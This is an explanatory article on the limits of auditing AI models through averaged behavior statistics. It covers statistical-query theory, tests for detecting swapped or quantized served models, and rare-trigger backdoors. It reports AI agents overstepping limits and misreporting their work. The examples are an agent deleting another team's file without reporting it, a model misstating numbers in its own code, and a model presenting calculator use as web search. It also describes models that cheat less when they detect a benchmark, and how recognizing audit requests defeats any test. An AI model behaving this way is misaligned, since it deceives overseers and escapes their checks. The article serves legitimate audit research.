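# What auditors can and cannot detect from aggregate statistics of model behavior

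## How an audit by averages works

An audit of an AI model is a series of tests of how the model behaves. The published result usually consists of averages, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, its error rate for each group of users, or the mean grade an automated judge gave its answers. Each of these is an aggregate statistic, meaning that a score is computed from each input and the model's output on it, then averaged over many inputs. Statistical-query learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what can be learned from such averages alone, and it includes proofs that some patterns cannot be detected from them. The theorems are about abstract functions and probability distributions, so applying them to a real audit requires modelling assumptions, which may fit that audit well or badly.

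### From a cheating rate to a statistical query

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the percentage of runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that the worst rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case of cheating, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

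In the theory, $x$ is an input and $f(x)$ is the model's output on it. Here, $x$ is a scenario with its files and instructions, and $f(x)$ is everything the agent wrote and did during the run. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so $x$ should also include the random numbers used in the run. The test inputs are drawn from the audit distribution. For the cheating benchmark, each draw picks one of the 25 scenarios with equal probability and then a run of that scenario. The score $q(x, f(x))$ is 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if it did not, and Gray Swan's percentage estimates the average of $q$ over the audit distribution.

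That average need not hold for any other distribution. On Gray Swan's scenarios, two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, tie at 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, which is still in development. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In one test environment, peralice also added a sentence at the top of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate there fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

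Gray Swan set out to measure a rate, but an auditor who suspects that a model conceals something is testing a hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that the model is clean, meaning it has no hidden behavior. The alternative is that it has a hidden behavior from a known family, though the auditor doesn't know the details. Suppose that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and that somebody may have altered a copy so that it also cheats whenever a task mentions one particular customer. The auditor knows that such alterations are possible but not which customer to look for. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2021) treats such problems as tests of one null distribution against a family of alternatives. The data come either from the null or from a randomly chosen member of the family, and the tester has to decide whether they came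 from the null.

A statistical query (SQ) is a request for the average of a score that the auditor chooses. The party that answers, the "oracle", may return any number $v$ with

$$\left|\,v - \mathbf{E}[q(x, f(x))]\,\right| \le \tau .$$

The oracle may return any value within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true average, including the least helpful one. If the altered agent's average lies within $\tau$ of the clean agent's, the oracle can return the clean average, and the auditor learns nothing from the query.

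*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) traces the statistical query model to a 1998 paper by Michael Kearns, who wanted a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate random errors in their training labels. Someone who knows how often labels are flipped can correct an average, though not any single label. An algorithm that needs only averages can therefore still learn from noisy data.

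### Any score, but one pair at a time

The auditor may use any score with values between 0 and 1. Brennan and colleagues point out that it need not be computable in a reasonable time. The score can be a keyword match or the verdict of another AI model that has read the entire transcript, and much current testing relies on such verdicts. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and label the run as cheating or not. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise tells readers to treat its cheating figures as what its transcript tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

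A better judge would correct those figures but would not help against an SQ lower bound, which covers every possible score, including that of a judge who never errs. The auditor in the theorems also has more freedom than a visitor to the tracker, who sees only the averages that Gray Swan chose to compute. The auditor can invent thousands of scores and have each one averaged.

The main restriction is that each score depends on only one input-output pair, so no query can compare two runs. How much this limits an audit depends on what counts as one pair, as a problem about graphs illustrates. Someone secretly adds edges to a random graph until some small set of vertices forms a clique, in which every vertex is joined to every other. Brennan and colleagues note that if the whole graph is a single sample, one query detects the clique by scoring 1 if the graph contains a clique of that size and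 0 otherwise. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) studies a two-sided version of the problem in which each sample is just one vertex's list of neighbours. It proves that when the clique is somewhat smaller than the square root of the number of vertices, the number of queries needed grows faster than any polynomial, even if each answer is more accurate than one graph's worth of samples would allow. By analogy, an auditor whose judge reads whole conversations can make more powerful queries than one whose judge grades single replies, and a theorem about the second auditor may not apply to the first.

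### What an average costs

No audit has an oracle. It has a finite number of test runs, and the auditor averages the score over them. Hoeffding's inequality gives the price. If $\hat p$ is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over $m$ independent draws, and $p$ is the true average, then

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| > \tau\,\right] \le 2e^{-2m\tau^2}.$$

With $k$ queries, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one answer is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $k$ times as large. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ therefore takes

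$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

samples, and the same samples serve for all the queries. For 1,000 queries with $\tau = 0.01$ and a 5% chance of failure, $\ln 40{,}000$ is about 10.6, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 53,000.

The number of samples an audit needs grows slowly with the number of queries but quickly with precision. At a tolerance of 0.01, a single query needs about 18,400 samples and a million queries need about 87,500. Halving the tolerance to 0.005 for the thousand queries quadruples the number of samples, to about 212,000.

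Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a score that is 1 half the time. Estimating the rate of a rare event takes fewer samples, because a score that is nearly always 0 varies less. If Gray Swan's 25 scenarios were independent draws from some larger supply of tasks, the inequality would guarantee only an error below 27 percentage points, at the same 5% risk. Yet Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about three points either way.

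Feldman and colleagues defined a second oracle, VSTAT($m$), to capture this. For a score between 0 and 1 with true average $p$, its answer may be off by at most

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{m},\ \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}\right).$$

The square root is the standard error of an average over $m$ independent yes-or-no scores, so VSTAT($m$) approximates an auditor with about $m$ samples. With $m$ = 10,000, the error can reach 0.5 percentage points for something that happens half the time, but only 0.1 points for something that happens in 1% of cases. For events rarer than one in 10,000, the error can reach the floor of $1/m$. This matches real sampling, since 10,000 runs will more often than not contain no instance of something that happens once in 20,000. Real averages sometimes have larger errors than VSTAT($m$) allows. Out of a thousand, a few will be off by three standard errors, so an auditor who wants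 every answer to be as good as VSTAT($m$) needs more than $m$ samples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of queries.

Both oracles may return errors chosen to mislead, unlike test results, but the impossibility theorems do not depend on such errors. Feldman and colleagues also analysed an honest oracle, which draws a fresh sample for every question and returns the correct yes-or-no score on it. They showed that queries to VSTAT, with $m$ a constant multiple of $t$, can simulate $t$ of these honest answers. A problem that is too hard to solve with VSTAT is therefore also too hard to solve with the honest oracle, with slightly different constants.

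### Asking again on the same data

The figure of 53,000 holds for queries that the auditor wrote down before seeing any answers. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) expresses the same bound in terms of error, which is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for averages over $n$ samples. But auditors usually look at a first batch of averages, notice something odd, and then use the same data to answer a more specific question. The guarantee no longer holds in that case, because a score chosen in response to chance patterns in a dataset will fit those patterns.

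Choosing a query based on earlier answers can produce a large error. Suppose an auditor has 53,000 recorded runs, in which the model failed at random half the time. The auditor also has 999 yes-or-no facts about each prompt, such as whether it contains a date or is longer than average. Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and is unrelated to failure and to the other facts. The auditor spends 999 queries asking how often each fact coincides with failure, and every answer is within the promised one percentage point of the true value, 50%. The thousandth query tests a rule that predicts failure by a majority vote of all 999 facts. A "yes" counts as a vote for failure if that fact coincided with failure more than half the time, and as a vote for success otherwise; a "no" counts the opposite way. The rule is right about 54.4% of the time on the recorded runs but only half the time on new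 ones. That error is more than four times the promised tolerance, even though the auditor used earlier answers to design only one query.

Using fresh data for every query would solve this problem, but a thousand queries would take 53 million samples. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began the search for a method that needs fewer in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They used differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person in it. In the simplest version, the data holder adds a little random noise to each average. The answers then depend hardly at all on any single record, which keeps the analyst from fitting queries to chance features of the sample. Dwork and colleagues showed that in principle the number of samples need grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of queries. *Algorithmic Stability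 for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proved a bound for a method that also runs in reasonable time. Reyzin gives this bound as roughly $\sqrt{k}/\tau^2$ samples, leaving out logarithmic factors. For a thousand queries, $\sqrt{k}$ is about 32, while the corresponding factor for fresh data each time is 1,000.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that models aren't trained on them. An auditor looking at the results too often is a separate problem.

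### What further access adds

Many audits go beyond averages and give the auditor sample access, which means individual input-output pairs drawn from the audit distribution. Reading these pairs can change how the auditor interprets a rate. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice read them and at first suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Sample access is also mathematically stronger, because the auditor can search for a rule that fits all the pairs together. Reyzin describes a class of rules that a learner can recover quickly from individual examples but not from any feasible number of statistical queries.

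Someone who can get exact averages over one fixed set of runs can ask for scores so narrow that they single out one run, and then recover that run piece by piece. For this reason, Feldman and colleagues make their honest oracle draw a new sample for every question. A statistical query hides individual pairs only because its answers are approximate.

Chosen-input access lets the auditor pick the inputs and see each output. Gray Swan's public contests, which it calls the Arena, work this way. In the contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and got past the safeguards in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them succeeded even once. Contestants can shape each message around the last reply, and so reach inputs that no fixed audit distribution would produce. The 2.8% is also an average, and it depends on who took part and how skilled they were.

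With white-box access, the auditor sees the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models as having closed weights, so the public cannot examine them this way. An auditor with the weights can run the model on any input, draw inputs from the audit distribution, and average the scores, so each kind of access includes the weaker ones. An SQ lower bound applies only to an auditor who sees nothing but the averages.

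### How a behavior escapes

A hidden behavior can be too rare for an audit by averages to detect. If it shows on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the audit distribution, it moves the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most $\varepsilon$. If the altered agent cheats on one extra task in 10,000, no query with a tolerance of 0.01 can reveal it, however good the judge is.

Common behaviors can also go undetected if their effects cancel. Suppose an altered model grades half of all job applicants slightly too high and the other half slightly too low, so that the mean grade stays the same. The auditor could detect the change with a score that treats the two halves differently, but would have to guess how the model divides the applicants. Some families contain so many nearly uncorrelated divisions that the average for any one query shifts noticeably for only a tiny share of them. The number of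 queries the auditor needs is then determined by the SQ dimension, which is the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the family.

Some behaviors leave ample evidence in the data, or even in the weights, but finding them would take an infeasible amount of computation. SQ lower bounds need no unproved assumptions, because they count queries and ignore computing time. Nobody can yet prove unconditionally that every efficient algorithm fails to find such a behavior. The argument has to rest on an assumption, usually one that cryptographers already rely on, or on partial evidence such as the failure of all low-degree tests. These tests compute a polynomial of small degree in all the samples together and compare it with a threshold.

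## A served model that has been changed

Averages work well for detecting changes that affect most of a model's outputs, even slightly. Companies that rent out AI models can make such changes without telling anyone. Many offer the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Customers send prompts to a company's endpoint (its internet address for that model) and get text back. To save money, the company may serve a smaller model or a quantized one, whose weights it has rounded to fewer bits. It may also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or add hidden instructions to every prompt. An auditor who suspects a change can download the original to use as the clean model and generate as many outputs from it as needed.

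A benchmark score is usually not sensitive enough to reveal that a served model has been changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several models with versions quantized to 8 bits. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% before quantization and 77.8% after, and Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9% both times. Because a single average changes so little, the auditor has to compare many of them.

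### Comparing two sets of outputs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, collects outputs from the reference model and the endpoint with the same settings, and tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the set, the endpoint is as likely as the reference model to give any particular output.

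Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt, let $p_{i,v}$ be the probability that the reference model puts token $v$ at position $i$ of its output, and let $q_{i,v}$ be the same probability for the endpoint. The distance between the two is

$$D = \sum_i \sum_v \left(p_{i,v} - q_{i,v}\right)^2,$$

which the auditor then averages over the prompts. Each $p_{i,v}$ is an aggregate statistic, the average of a score that is 1 if token $v$ appears at position $i$ and 0 if it does not. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with 25 prompts and outputs of up to 50 tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so for that model $D$ combines about 160 million differences between averages.

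Nobody could estimate 160 million averages from the 250 outputs per model that the test typically uses, but the auditor only needs the sum. Multiplying out the square gives three terms. The sum of $p_{i,v}^2$ over all tokens is the probability that two independent reference outputs have the same token at position $i$, and the other two terms have similar meanings. If $k(y, y')$ counts the positions at which two outputs agree, then

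$$D = \mathbf{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbf{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbf{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ come from the reference model and $z$ and $z'$ from the endpoint. Suppose that the reference model begins its answer with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the endpoint says "yes" 70% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.08, which is also $0.2^2 + 0.2^2$.

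Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the function $k$ a kernel. In general, the MMD turns each output into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each model, and takes the squared distance between the two averages. The kernel lets the auditor compute this distance without writing out the lists. With ten outputs per prompt from each source, the auditor counts agreements in 45 pairs within each source and 100 pairs across them. The estimate leaves out comparisons of an output with itself because they would count sampling noise as a difference.

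A single statistical query could in principle detect the same change. The auditor would score each output by summing $p_{i,v} - q_{i,v}$ over the tokens it contains, and the average score would differ between the two models by exactly $D$. But to define this score, the auditor would already have to know how the endpoint differs. The pairwise test gets this information from the endpoint's outputs, so it needs sample access.

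To set the threshold, the auditor draws both sets of outputs from the reference model, computes the estimate, and repeats this 1,000 times. An endpoint fails if its estimate exceeds 95% of those values, so an unchanged endpoint fails about 5% of the time. This false-alarm rate follows from the procedure for any model, but the chance of catching a real change, called the power of the test, has to be measured in experiments.

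The test's power also depends on the kernel. A kernel that counts only identical outputs would detect any difference given enough samples, but 250 long outputs may not include a single duplicate. A kernel that counts the positions where two outputs agree needs far less data but misses some differences. For example, if one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, both models produce each token equally often at each position, so $D$ is zero.

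### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text), with an average of ten outputs per prompt. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The fine-tuning had changed outputs on an unrelated subject, and averages are useful because changes can spread in this way.

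Commercial endpoints often return text without token boundaries, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. Using characters, the test always detected the replacement of Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini, and detected its replacement with Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version of the same model 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, all serving one of four Llama models. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted two reference versions, with 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so that an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, eight of them on Wikipedia prompts and the other three only on prompts about coding or general chat. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published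 weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. At the most expensive endpoint, an audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts.

An auditor can't tell from a failed test what changed or whether the change matters. In a later study, Mistral 7B failed every trial of the MMD test at an endpoint run by Hugging Face. The endpoint was dropping the space at the start of each response, and the failure rate fell to 21% once the researchers restored the space.

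*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes asking an endpoint questions with one-token answers, recording how often it gives each answer, and accepting the endpoint if these frequencies are close enough to the reference model's.

### Following one behavior over time

An auditor may not care about changes that don't affect safety, such as missing spaces. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tracks a single behavior. A program scores each output between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and the auditor compares the current model's scores with those of an earlier version that passed its evaluation.

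Such an audit may run for months, and repeated testing produces false alarms. An auditor who ran a fresh test every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the model never changed. Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the auditor scores both models' outputs, obtaining $b$ for the old model and $b'$ for the new one, and multiplies the wealth by

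$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Its values stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth never becomes negative. The auditor is willing to ignore a change if the averages of $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every permitted network. In that case the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

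The auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the audit runs and whenever the auditor looks. If the model has changed and the bets increase the wealth by about 1% per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

Richter and colleagues tried this test on three open-weight models. They had removed each model's safety training by further fine-tuning, saving ten versions along the way. With $\varepsilon$ set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, and more altered versions took fewer prompts to detect. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. In a separate experiment on translation quality, about 100 prompts were enough to distinguish Llama 3 8B from a much better translator in nearly every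 run.

The result covers only the behavior the auditor chose to score. Richter and colleagues also say their test is not designed for very isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never show up on general prompts.

### One response per prompt

A company may also send only a share $s$ of its requests to the cheaper model. Every average then moves only $s$ times as far, and $D$, a sum of squares, is multiplied by $s^2$. At a 20% share, $D$ is one twenty-fifth of its full size. Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and mixed in outputs from 8-bit versions. At a 20% share, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

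*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gets more information from each request. The auditor sends the API 100 prompts from real conversations, once each, and has the reference model answer each prompt 100 times. At every position in a response, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. A response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a response made up entirely of the most likely tokens scores zero.

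The auditor then finds where the endpoint's response falls among the 100 reference responses to the same prompt. If the endpoint serves the reference model, every position is equally likely, so the 100 positions should spread evenly between the lowest and the highest. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test. The test compares the share of positions below each cutoff with the expected share and adds up the squared differences, so it too combines many averages.

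Zhu and colleagues gave their test and the MMD test 100 requests each, and measured power as the share of substituted traffic rose from none to all. The table gives the average power over that range. A test that detected substitution no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

| Change to the served model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
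| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hidden jailbreak instruction | 0.888 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, hidden jailbreak instruction | 0.895 | 0.802 |

The rank-based test is better at detecting 4-bit versions and hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards. Neither test detects 8-bit versions well at this budget. Zhu and colleagues traced the Hugging Face failures to a missing space. Their test, which doesn't compare text character by character, failed that endpoint in only 19% of trials.

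Some endpoints also report the probability the model assigned to each token it generated. Cai and colleagues found these probabilities a much stronger signal than text, though they vary somewhat with hardware and software. A company can also stop reporting them.

### Which prompts the auditor sends

All these tests compare models on the prompts the auditor sends. *Trust from afar* (ICML 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters, using fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored variants of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Whether a test caught a variant depended mainly on the prompts, and less on how the model had been modified. One backdoored variant passed on every ordinary distribution of prompts, but a single prompt designed with the trigger in mind exposed it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write that prompt, and a rare trigger will seldom turn up by chance.

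The company may also be able to tell which requests come from an auditor. Suppose it answers those with the genuine model and all others with a cheaper one. The auditor's data then have the same distribution as an honest company's, so any test, however many samples it uses, raises the alarm with the same probability as for an honest company, which is at most the false-alarm rate. The same argument applies if the company is honest but the model itself recognizes tests and behaves differently during them.

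Unlike the limits on statistical queries, this one remains even with full sample access and unlimited computing time. The auditor can only try to make audit requests look like other users' requests. Zhu and colleagues had this in mind when they chose prompts from real conversations and sent each one once, whereas the MMD test, as they ran it, repeats every prompt ten times. They did not try their test against a company that knows how the test works.

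### Proving each response

A company that cooperates can use cryptography to prove which model it is serving. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that commits the company to them without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each response that the committed weights produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) adds a proof of the model's evaluation results, tied to the same weights. A company that gave auditors one model and customers another could not then produce valid proofs for both.

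In 2025 Gao and colleagues judged such proofs far too slow for language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes per prediction for a 68-million-parameter network. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) is much faster, proving a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving the sequence still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. The company also has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and that version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs gradually leak information about the weights, so Solberg intends them for open-weight models.

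Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype whose proofs keep the weights secret. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of an ordinary response. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

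Special hardware is an alternative with less overhead. Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed environment and certify which software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by less than 3% when an 8-billion-parameter model handled 64 requests at once. The auditor then has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer (see the page for *AViD Workshop 2026*).

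Neither method shows whether the committed weights contain a backdoor. If they do, the proofs will still be valid for every response, including the harmful ones.

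## Harmful behavior on rare inputs

The tests for a swapped model work because the swap affects nearly every response. A model that misbehaves on only a few inputs can shift an average only slightly, and the limit given earlier takes one line to derive. Suppose the clean model $f_0$ and the altered model $f_1$ agree on every input outside a trigger set, which makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the audit distribution. For any score $q$ between 0 and 1,

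$$\left|\,\mathbf{E}[q(x,f_1(x))]-\mathbf{E}[q(x,f_0(x))]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbf{E}\left|\,q(x,f_1(x))-q(x,f_0(x))\,\right| \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

because the two scores are equal outside the trigger set and differ by at most 1 inside it.

If $\varepsilon \le 2\tau$, the number halfway between the two averages is within $\tau$ of both, so an oracle with tolerance $\tau$ may return it for either model. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a model could misbehave on 2% of inputs and every answer would still fit a clean model. Asking more questions doesn't help, since the oracle can answer each one this way.

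### Counting the right thing

Rare triggers are hard to find even with sample access. The chance that $m$ random inputs all miss the trigger set is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If one in a million inputs is a trigger, 100,000 samples have a 9.5% chance of containing one, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million samples. The auditor must also recognize the bad output among those millions.

An average can do about as well as this if the auditor knows what harm to count, because the VSTAT oracle is more accurate for rare events than for common ones. Suppose the altered model leaks a password in one response out of 1,000, and the clean model never does. The refusal rate, which is around 50%, differs between the two models by at most 0.001, well within VSTAT(10,000)'s error of 0.005. But an auditor who uses the same oracle to count leaked passwords will get an answer of at most 0.0001 for the clean model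 and at least about 0.0007 for the altered one.

The gap widens as the behavior gets rarer. To be sure of detecting a one-in-a-million change in a 50% rate, the auditor needs VSTAT($m$) with $m$ around a trillion. Counting the harm itself takes an $m$ of about 2.6 million, close to the number of samples needed by an auditor who reads every output. When the auditor counts the harm directly, detection is hard because the trigger is rare, and seeing only averages adds little difficulty.

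This advantage depends on the clean model having a harm score of zero. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs, the required $m$ rises from 2.6 million to about 40 billion. An auditor who can see the samples could instead reread the flagged outputs, about 30,000 out of 3 million.

Rounding also hides rare behavior, no matter how many runs are measured. If a rate is published as a percentage to one decimal place, as Gray Swan's cheating rates are, any behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 2,000 runs appears as 0.0%. Adding noise of a fixed size, as a data holder might do for privacy, has a similar effect.

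### Replaying a million conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large audit based on rates of misbehavior. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write another. A grading model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and OpenAI uses the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

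OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also says that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. Its chance of appearing is again 9.5%, because for rare triggers the chance depends only on the product $m\varepsilon$.

The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a different cause. The model sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect replay, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. More samples would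 not have corrected the forecast, because they would have come from the same faulty replay.

Outside auditors can't see private conversations. When OpenAI used a public collection called WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates with that error are still useful for behaviors common enough to count.

### Rare in testing, common in use

Users may also send inputs that differ from those in the audit. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies an auditor who must use pre-release tests to estimate the rate of harm after release. The trigger set has probability at most $\varepsilon$ in the audit distribution and at least $\delta$ in deployment. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow, whose owner then drives only in a snowy region. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm between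 trigger inputs and all others, on a scale where harm runs from 0 to 1.

A passive evaluator draws $m$ inputs at random from the audit distribution and may read every output in full. For any method of turning those outputs into an estimate, the expected error on either the clean or the altered model is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the sample contains no trigger, and the altered model's outputs are then identical to a clean model's. The two models' true rates of harm differ by at least $\delta L$, so any single estimate is at least $\delta L/2$ away from one of them. The proof first turns the estimate into a yes-or-no guess, which weakens the bound by another factor of two. If triggers are one in a million inputs in the audit but one in ten in deployment, and always cause full harm, an evaluator with 100,000 samples has an expected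 error of at least 2.3 percentage points on one of the two models.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, and could simply test the car in snow. To prove a bound for this evaluator, Srivastava places the trigger set at random. A random function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with numbers below $\varepsilon$ are triggers. The numbers for any $m$ inputs are independent, so earlier misses give no clue about where to look next. Each new query hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, and the chance of any hit in $m$ queries is at most $m\varepsilon$. The worst-case expected error is at least

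$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This statement is much weaker because $\varepsilon$ has replaced $\delta$. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 100,000 queries, it guarantees an error of only about 0.2 in a million. Srivastava explains that this construction can't give more because a randomly placed set takes up, on average, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any distribution fixed in advance, including the deployment distribution. A random trigger that is rare in testing is therefore, on average, just as rare in use. For it to be common in use, whoever supplies the deployment inputs must know a secret about the trigger that the evaluator doesn't. Srivastava constructs such a case using a cryptographic assumption.

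Unlike an attacker who planted a backdoor, ordinary users would not know which inputs trigger the harmful behavior. A randomly placed flaw matters for ordinary users mainly because there are so many of them. If one reply in a million is harmful, a service that answers a billion messages a day would produce about 1,000 harmful replies daily.

Both bounds assume that the altered model behaves exactly like the clean one on every input outside the trigger set. Real alterations often affect other inputs too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, fine-tuning a model on computer code changed its answers to Wikipedia prompts. Srivastava also notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

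Srivastava shows that an auditor with white-box access can estimate a model's rate of harm with a probe, which uses the model's internal state to detect whether a trigger is active. However, the auditor's advantage comes from the samples of deployment inputs that the theorem also provides, which would be enough without a probe. The theorem requires about 990,000 samples from each distribution to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even if the probe is perfect. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor could get the same accuracy and confidence by running the model on about 18,400 deployment inputs and averaging the harm.

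### Making the rare output common

The sample counts so far assume that the auditor encounters harmful cases at their natural frequency. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution in which harm is more common, then corrects for the change. If a case has probability $p$ in the original distribution and $q$ in the new one, the auditor multiplies its score by $p/q$. Suppose the new distribution makes every harmful case 100,000 times as likely. A harm with a natural rate of one in a million then appears in a tenth of the samples, and the auditor weights each harmful case by 1/100,000. A thousand samples would contain about 100 harmful cases, whereas ordinary sampling would almost certainly produce none.

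A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random and each request was tried 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

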